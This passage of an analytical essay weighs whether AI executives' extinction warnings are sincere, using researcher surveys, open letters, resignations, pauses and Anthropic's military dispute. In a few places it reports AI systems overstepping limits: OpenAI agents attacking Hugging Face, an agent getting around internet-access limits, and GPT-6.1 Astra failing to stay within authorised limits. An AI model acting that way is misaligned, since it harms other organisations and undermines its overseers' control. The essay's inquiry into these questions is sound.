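Obsolete found that, among the current leaders of these firms, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never once worried about it. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, since he told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

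Lovely concluded that most of the industry wants to avoid regulation, and that the founders who warn of extinction cared about AI for years before they had large businesses. He wrote that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had. He also quoted an unnamed AI company employee who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine.

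A weakness of this comparison is that a young company and a rich one need different things. Frightened legislators could damage Apple's and Amazon's established products. A young AI developer has to persuade investors to pay billions of dollars for something that doesn't exist yet, and one way to describe its potential is to say it could end the world. Alarm could therefore help OpenAI and hurt Amazon. One of Lovely's readers added that a single company can profit from opposing messages. Microsoft's code-sharing site GitHub argued against regulating open-source AI, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open.

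Executives who played down the danger also had interests to protect. Citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Lovely describes a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. So leaders who play down the danger aren't a neutral comparison group for those who warn about it.

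Disagreements within a company are more informative, because colleagues all benefit when it does well. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the danger. Microsoft's interests alone can't explain why they disagreed, though a chief executive has more reason to reassure shareholders.

The contrast between companies has also become less sharp. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta also signed the June 2026 letter about AI and biological weapons, according to Axios. But the letter is a narrower warning than one about extinction.

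### What researchers say when asked

University researchers make a better comparison group, since many understand the technology and own no part of an AI developer. The best-known surveys of them come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its October 2023 survey got responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those invited.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. The plainest asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second added a 100-year limit, and the third asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI. The plain version drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

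The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Half of the respondents said 5% or less, so Musk at about 20% and Amodei at 10 to 25% are more worried than the typical researcher. On a separate question, though, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this figure as evidence of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. That overstates the agreement, because the other 62% put the chance below 10%.

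The 2023 figures are no longer current. AI Impacts published its fourth survey, with 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can favour this because they fear job losses or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure how many expect extinction.

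Researchers look much less alarmed when nobody suggests extinction to them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in mid-2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 replies. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with human values or under human control. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

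O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts, which they note focuses on existential risk, for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for a probability of extinction. The criticism is reasonable, but both results can be true. A researcher may see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because he can already see it happening. His fear of extinction would not show up in a survey that asked only for his main worry. On the other hand, people who have hardly thought about extinction may still give a probability when asked for one.

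*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 specialists consulted in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers in further rounds. On average, the panel estimated that, without new precautions, there was a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%.

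However, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm as grave as a worldwide collapse of democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period. The panel's 12% and Amodei's estimate describe different events, so quoting them side by side would wrongly suggest agreement.

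Panellists also rated only the risks in which they had expertise, so the figure for dangerous capabilities came from people who had chosen to study them. When all the panellists picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities and 23.5% chose the concentration of power and wealth among those who own AI. If the "losing their own control" explanation is right, we would expect informed outsiders to worry about the companies at least as much as about AI itself, as these experts do, but this result is also compatible with a real danger from AI.

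### Researchers inside and outside companies

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% at universities. If commercial motives produced the alarm, we would expect the opposite, with company researchers more worried than university researchers.

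Severin Field, a researcher on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, made a similar comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, about 10% of those he emailed. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
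| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but the difference could easily be chance. The gap was 0.3 points, and because only about 16% of respondents worked in industry, it would have to reach roughly 0.7 to be statistically significant. The safety researchers differ from everyone else by far more than that, but their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They may be alarmed because they have studied the danger, or they may have become safety researchers because they were already alarmed. Their jobs also depend on other people thinking the danger is serious.

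Field thinks much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of his respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation may also run the other way, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field also had participants read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and no passage clearly changed their minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the view that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments.

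Company researchers also see unreleased models, so they differ from academics in what they know as well as what they stand to gain. If staff at frontier developers were more frightened than academics, it could be because they own shares or because they have seen more. The surveys also group them with people at other firms, most of which don't train frontier models. The findings are therefore evidence against the idea that working in industry makes people alarmed, but they are weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

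Low response rates add another uncertainty. Suppose 10% of researchers are very worried about AI, and that 14% of them answer a survey, compared with 7% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 7.7%, and 18% of the replies would come from very worried people, nearly twice their true share. If sceptics were more likely to reply, the survey would understate worry instead. AI Impacts found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not compare response rates by opinion because it did not know the views of people who hadn't replied.

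An event at Harvard shows how far self-selection can go. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts, before the speakers began. The average among the researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend a discussion of extinction. Most of them presumably had no AI to sell, and they were far more alarmed than the AI leaders are.

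### What a signature means

People sign open letters for many reasons, so signatures are not a reliable count of worried experts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published the pause letter in March 2023, asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It soon had more than 50,000 signatures. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that has not been peer reviewed, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

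Almost none of the signatories who explained their views had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, hurry regulators, or get the public's attention. Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs, and a few companies gaining too much power. One exception, James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

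These people were mostly academics with little to gain from frightening anyone about AI. Their alarm was real, but it was mostly not about extinction, so counting names on the pause letter would exaggerate how many experts shared Musk's fear. Counting names on the 2023 extinction statement is less misleading because its single sentence is about extinction, though someone can agree that a risk should be a priority without thinking it likely.

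The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked only for the means to slow AI down, so someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%. It does show that concern extends well beyond the chief executives, since most of the signatories don't raise money or give speeches as part of their jobs. But many AI company employees own shares, so they have a considerable financial stake too, and signing took little courage when Amodei had signed and OpenAI had helped with the wording.

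The letter also leaves out the views of everyone who didn't sign. Five months earlier, during a run of resignations and public warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without damaging society. One OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote at the time that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". Even if he and the signatories were sincere, they may not have been representative of their colleagues.

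### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google at 75 to speak freely about AI's risks, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes. If Google had wanted alarm for commercial reasons, he would hardly have needed to leave to voice it. He has kept warning since, with no employer to promote. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

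Hinton gained a great deal of attention as a pioneer warning about his own invention. But he was already among the most honoured people in his field, and the warning reflects badly on his life's work. His case is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. It does show that someone with access to the same technology could become frightened of it without profiting from the fear.

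Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. He had no obvious reason to flatter them, as he was accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. His account agrees with what Lovely's anonymous source had said nearly three years earlier, though neither gave outsiders a way to check. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said publicly that he too believed AI could kill everyone, so the belief doesn't seem to depend on whether someone left or stayed.

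Other former employees are unconvinced. Heidy Khlaaf, once a safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or possible to prove wrong. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts extinction without saying how or when. She knows the industry from the inside, has no AI to sell and does not share the leaders' alarm, which is what the commercial explanation would predict. But she also has a cause, since AI Now wants attention on the harm that technology companies are already doing.

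Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI has some such interest. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. David Krueger, who warns that society is handing more and more power to AI, runs Evitable, a nonprofit devoted to large-scale AI risks, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Lovely suggests listening to Yoshua Bengio because he never joined a big technology company, but Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI and needs donors. Academics in general gain standing when their field seems important, whether people expect it to cure cancer or end the world. These rewards are much smaller than a founder's shares, and they don't all favour alarm.

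### How worried people end up at the same companies

A larger problem for all these comparisons is that people choose where they work. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and 1,000 of them are seriously alarmed about AI. If 5% of the alarmed researchers and 0.5% of the others joined a company that says it was founded to make AI safe, the company would have 50 alarmed researchers and 45 others. More than half of its researchers would be alarmed, compared with a tenth of the field, even if nobody had lied or changed their mind because of the job.

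In the example, people at this company were afraid first, and their fear led them to the job that made them rich. An outsider who found that they were both richer and more frightened than professors might wrongly conclude that money had produced the fear. Something similar may have happened with founders, since Legg was writing about the danger before DeepMind existed, and Altman before OpenAI did. Self-selection can also hide a commercial effect, because people who disliked exaggerated warnings might have avoided the company or left it early.

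A survey could distinguish these possibilities by following the same researchers as they move between universities and companies. If the job creates the alarm, their estimates should rise after they join a company that benefits from it, whereas they should already be high if worried people seek out such companies. AI Impacts, O'Donovan and Field all questioned people at a single point in their careers, so their results can't show whether the job or the alarm came first. Hinton spoke more freely after he left a company, and Altman sounded calmer for a while as his company grew. Both changes are the opposite of what the simple commercial explanation predicts, but either man might have revised his opinion because the technology's abilities were changing too.

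## What the companies and their staff gave up, and what they did not

A researcher gives up nothing by telling a survey that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. In 2026 the companies did give something up when they stopped training runs, held back models and lost government work, and so did the few employees who left shares behind. That same year, the companies dropped a promise, released new models and ordered vast amounts of computing. An act is evidence of a belief only if someone without that belief would probably have avoided it, so it helps to estimate how much each act sacrificed.

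### The pauses, and whether they have ended

OpenAI stopped work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a pause in some of the reinforcement learning for the company's newest models, the part of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

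Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. On 30 November it postponed its next large model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

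| What stopped | When | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September | OpenAI set no date, and had announced no end by early October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Still shelved in early October |
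| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Presumably, since Anthropic described a pause of several weeks |
| Training of Anthropic's next large model | From November to January at the earliest | No, as of early December |
| General release of new advanced Anthropic models | Announced 30 November | No, as of early December |

In a passage quoted by The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called the six-week November delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay's financial cost can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. That is about $7.5 billion every six weeks. The delay postpones only what the next model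 would have added to this revenue. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, an invented figure, waiting six weeks would cost $1.5 billion. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion from its share sale less than two weeks earlier.

The company also gave up some of its engineers' time. Nolan reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This is harder to dismiss than a delay, because those people cannot work on new capabilities while reassigned. But smaller-scale research continues during the pause, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged it would make up for part of the delay.

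Even a company with no fear of AI would have wanted some of what Anthropic did with the time. One aim was to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them gets the product without paying to develop it. Investors didn't seem to regard the delay as a disaster, since the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

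In the same post, the blogger asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. The blogger complains that the company presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. But he accepts that the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before it received the money from its share sale.

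Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier delay. It held back its Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During the delay, Anthropic still gave Mythos to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences.

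OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, even though cancelling a release sounds more drastic than delaying one. An agent that exceeds its instructions could delete a customer's files or break into someone else's network, so even a company unconcerned about existential risk would hesitate to sell it.

### A pause as insurance

American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose from a pier. A company should take a precaution if

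B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose an AI company faces a 4% chance of an accident that would cost it $5 billion in damages (these figures are invented). A pause that cuts the chance to 1% saves the company an average of $150 million (3% of $5 billion). If the pause costs $100 million, it is worth making even if the company's managers don't believe AI could cause human extinction.

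The attack on Hugging Face changed these figures for OpenAI. Until July, OpenAI could have argued that nobody expected its agents to attack another company. The attack made a repeat foreseeable, and a jury might consider OpenAI reckless if it carried on unchanged, which can lead to punitive damages. OpenAI therefore had a good legal reason to pause, whether or not its leaders feared anything worse.

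This explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Shareholders may sue a newly listed company if it hides a danger that later damages the business, but Anthropic could have protected itself by disclosing the danger, without delaying anything.

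Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent accidents whose survivors could sue. A precaution against a danger that would never reach a court is therefore better evidence that the company believes the danger is real. Anthropic has begun one such precaution, a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, its capability researchers would go without the newest one for 56 days, or about 15% of the year, which is a real but modest sacrifice. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, so he is asking rivals to accept a much longer wait than Anthropic has yet accepted alone.

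A pause can also help a company argue for new rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses in arguing for regulation. A slowdown across the whole industry might also save them money. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reasons that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so investors could see a clearer route to profit if the companies spent less on the race. His argument works only if rivals slow down too, so it cannot explain a pause by one company.

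### Altman's postponed share sale

In September, Altman called a stock market listing "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027, Randall reported. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November. The sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Altman therefore let a close competitor raise money from the public first, which is a real sacrifice if the race depends on funding.

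But he has only postponed the sale, and a chief executive who cared only about the price of the shares could have done the same. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack and its own pauses in a prospectus, and investors might have offered less as a result.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, suggested a much stricter test. He told CNBC that investors need not worry about talk of a slowdown unless the companies gave up going public, using more computing and training more models, and "that's not what they're saying". Altman had given up going public, at least for a while, and Amodei had met none of the conditions. But few people who fear AI would pass this test, because it fails anyone who thinks that stopping alone would make things worse.

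### Two things Anthropic would not do for the military

The US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to *AI and Its Discontents*, a magazine essay in Dispatches. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain. They banned the company, and businesses that used its products, from government contracts. OpenAI soon stepped in, and Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems.

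The contract was a small loss. Even if Anthropic had earned the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 2% of the $9 billion a year it was taking in at the end of 2025. The ban on its customers was much more dangerous, since many large firms sell something to the government. Anthropic's revenue still grew more than sevenfold by the end of July, but its leaders could not have known in February that it would. The refusal may have won over some customers and recruits, but it was a very risky way to attract them, and a company interested only in sales would probably have given way.

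This refusal is better evidence of conviction than most of the pauses, though the conviction is more about particular uses of AI than about extinction. One of the refused uses, weapons beyond human control, is close to the loss of control that Amodei warns about. A government using AI to watch its own citizens is a different danger, because the AI does what its owners want.

The dispute was also about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's models. The government demanded that the company remove its restrictions on them, and Anthropic refused. Its supporters can say that any seller may refuse a sale, while its opponents can say that nobody elected Amodei to decide what the military may do. The refusal also fits the theory that AI leaders fear losing their own control, because someone who only wanted to keep authority over his own technology would have refused too.

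Anthropic's response would help separate the two motives if Congress wrote the same limits into law and took the decision away from the company. Anthropic has not faced that choice. But in November Amodei proposed giving the government power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, which someone who only wanted to keep authority would be unlikely to suggest. The National reported that the court fight over the military restrictions was still going on that month.

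### The promise Anthropic dropped, and the computing it bought

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before the government's ban, and removed the company's commitment to pause alone. The 2023 version had committed Anthropic not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this might have forced the company to pause even while competitors carried on. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

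A promise of this kind is easy to keep while the models are weak and hard to keep once they are strong. By dropping it in 2026, Anthropic kept the reputation it had gained from the promise and avoided the larger sacrifices that would have come later. A company that made the promise as marketing would do this, but so might one that sincerely feared AI and had decided that pausing alone would only give the lead to a more careless competitor.

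The November delay makes the change look less cynical, because Anthropic paused without asking any rival to do the same. But outsiders no longer have the check they had under the old policy, when they could compare a model with a written standard and accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Now Anthropic alone decides when the pause should end.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. He had never offered to stop releasing models, so these releases did not break a promise, but they show that the company had not yet given up a major product for the slowdown he called for.

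Anthropic's computing purchases are larger than anything it gave up. In the 11 months to August 2026 it agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments, covering 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to figures from The Information that Randall cited. Its record share sale would pay for less than a sixth of that. This spending is weak evidence of what the company believes, but it may affect later decisions. If Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, a long pause in 2028 will cost much more than a six-week one did in 2026.

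How a company divides its computing between safety and other research could be more informative than the total. In one sample week, about 6% of AI research computing went to safety. That sounds low for people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but many safety experiments need far less computing than training a large model, and a single week may be unusual. The figure also depends on how a company classifies work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

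In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A leader can mean such a promise and still break it when another team needs the same machines for a product launch. But it was a poor sign that OpenAI would not give safety work the computing power it had said the problem required.

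### The "MisAnthropic Statement"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics criticised the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised both this statement and the 2023 warning about extinction that Amodei signed.

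Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it, weakening its scaling policy in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is correct, but only about the commitment to pause. Max Tegmark, a physicist and signatory, added that Anthropic's leaders warn in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. But Anthropic made little secret of what it told investors, since its public prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.

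The signatories otherwise disagree widely about AI. Steven Pinker, who thinks the extinction scenarios are self-refuting, signed alongside Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that everyone will die. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Their agreement therefore shows that people can find Anthropic's conduct inconsistent whatever they think of the danger, but it provides no evidence about how dangerous AI is. Exame also points out that the letter is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

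Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was accusing Anthropic of self-deception, not of inventing its fear. Self-deception is a harder charge to answer than lying because a sincere person can be guilty of it.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei's essay twelve days later is the closest thing to a reply. In it, he conceded that the company had made many mistakes and that its lead also speeds up the whole field. But he said it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of that lead for its mission. The Mythos delay and the military dispute support this claim, but the scaling policy does not.

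### If somebody will build it anyway

Amodei argues that people who fear AI may still have good reason to build it, because if others will develop it regardless, a careful company at the front can make the outcome safer. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. OpenAI's promise in September to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is an example of this kind of influence.

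The argument depends on how much the careful company speeds everyone up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and that its good example lowers this by five points. If the extra competition adds four points because everybody has less time to prepare, the chance is 19% and the company should build. If it adds six, the chance is 21% and the company should have stayed out. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

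Anyone with a rival can also use the defence. Altman used it about Google in 2015, and Amodei uses it about authoritarian states. If it justified every training run and every release, it could not guide conduct, and an observer could learn nothing from seeing a company follow it. So it matters what a company that believed the defence would refuse to do.

A company whose main fear was that China would get there first would want to avoid helping Chinese developers, so it would think carefully before releasing a model quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and pick up ideas from published research. By this estimate, American companies give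 away about half of their possible lead, and every new release gives their followers more to learn from. Anthropic did think carefully before releasing Mythos quickly, but it did so because it feared hackers.

A leader who believed in the danger would also use some of America's lead over China to work on safety. ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down more than most people think without falling behind. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Similarly, if each step forward in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a company that gives up half its computing falls back by only about a third of a step. These arguments apply to all American companies slowing down together, since a company that slowed alone could still lose to an American competitor.

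Someone who believed in the danger would also try hard to get an agreement before concluding that the race was unavoidable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiating. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Amodei disagree about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects this to take many years, far longer than America's lead would allow. If Lifland is right, winning the race would be of little use, because the winner would not know how to control what it had built.

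Amodei names one condition for stopping. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he doesn't say what would change his mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Apparently, Amodei can still believe it is possible without one. The old scaling policy was more useful here because it tied a pause to the protections actually in place rather than to what the chief executive believed was possible.

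Conditional offers to stop are even harder to test. The blogger at techtrenches.dev called Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of them would always refuse. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), who numbered 1,386 by the latest count, agree that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. Until such tools exist, nobody can meet Anthropic's condition. A joint slowdown might also break competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal.

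Outside evaluators with an employee's access can see whether a training run has started, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could confirm a pause there and at any other company that lets them in, but not at a Chinese company that keeps them out. Admitting evaluators is therefore a better sign of sincerity than promising to stop, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to fear from evaluators than from making a promise.

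### People who left shares behind

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to Kevin Roose of The New York Times, and Kokotajlo said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024, after Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the arrangement, OpenAI withdrew the threat.

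He kept the money in the end, but he did not know he would when he refused to sign. It is hard to see what he would have gained by refusing if he thought the danger was imaginary. He could have signed, kept the shares and said nothing. A grudge against OpenAI might explain the refusal, though few people would risk 85% of their family's wealth over a grudge. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the group for which Lifland writes, so he has a professional interest in alarm about AI that he did not have when he refused.

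Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value because the number of shares he gave up is not public. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, meaning that he would have received them only by staying. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked money that was already his. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier that year and at about $1.5 trillion ten weeks after Coxon resigned, so the shares he gave up had probably become more valuable.

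*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. He had little reason to expect that many, because Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and a warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million. Lichtenberg also warns against treating the size of the audience as proof. People tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, even if it is false. The support of Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, is stronger evidence, because he called Coxon's account of what staff believe "broadly accurate" while working for the company Coxon had accused.

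Not every resignation is a sacrifice. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. He moved from one well-paid job to another and kept working on the problem he said OpenAI had neglected. His move is evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence of how much he would give up for his beliefs.

Neither Altman nor Amodei has had to make a choice quite like Kokotajlo's. Shareholders bear part of the cost of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay. Even if the delay cost $1.5 billion, that would be about a thousandth of Anthropic's value.

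## What the companies asked of governments and told investors

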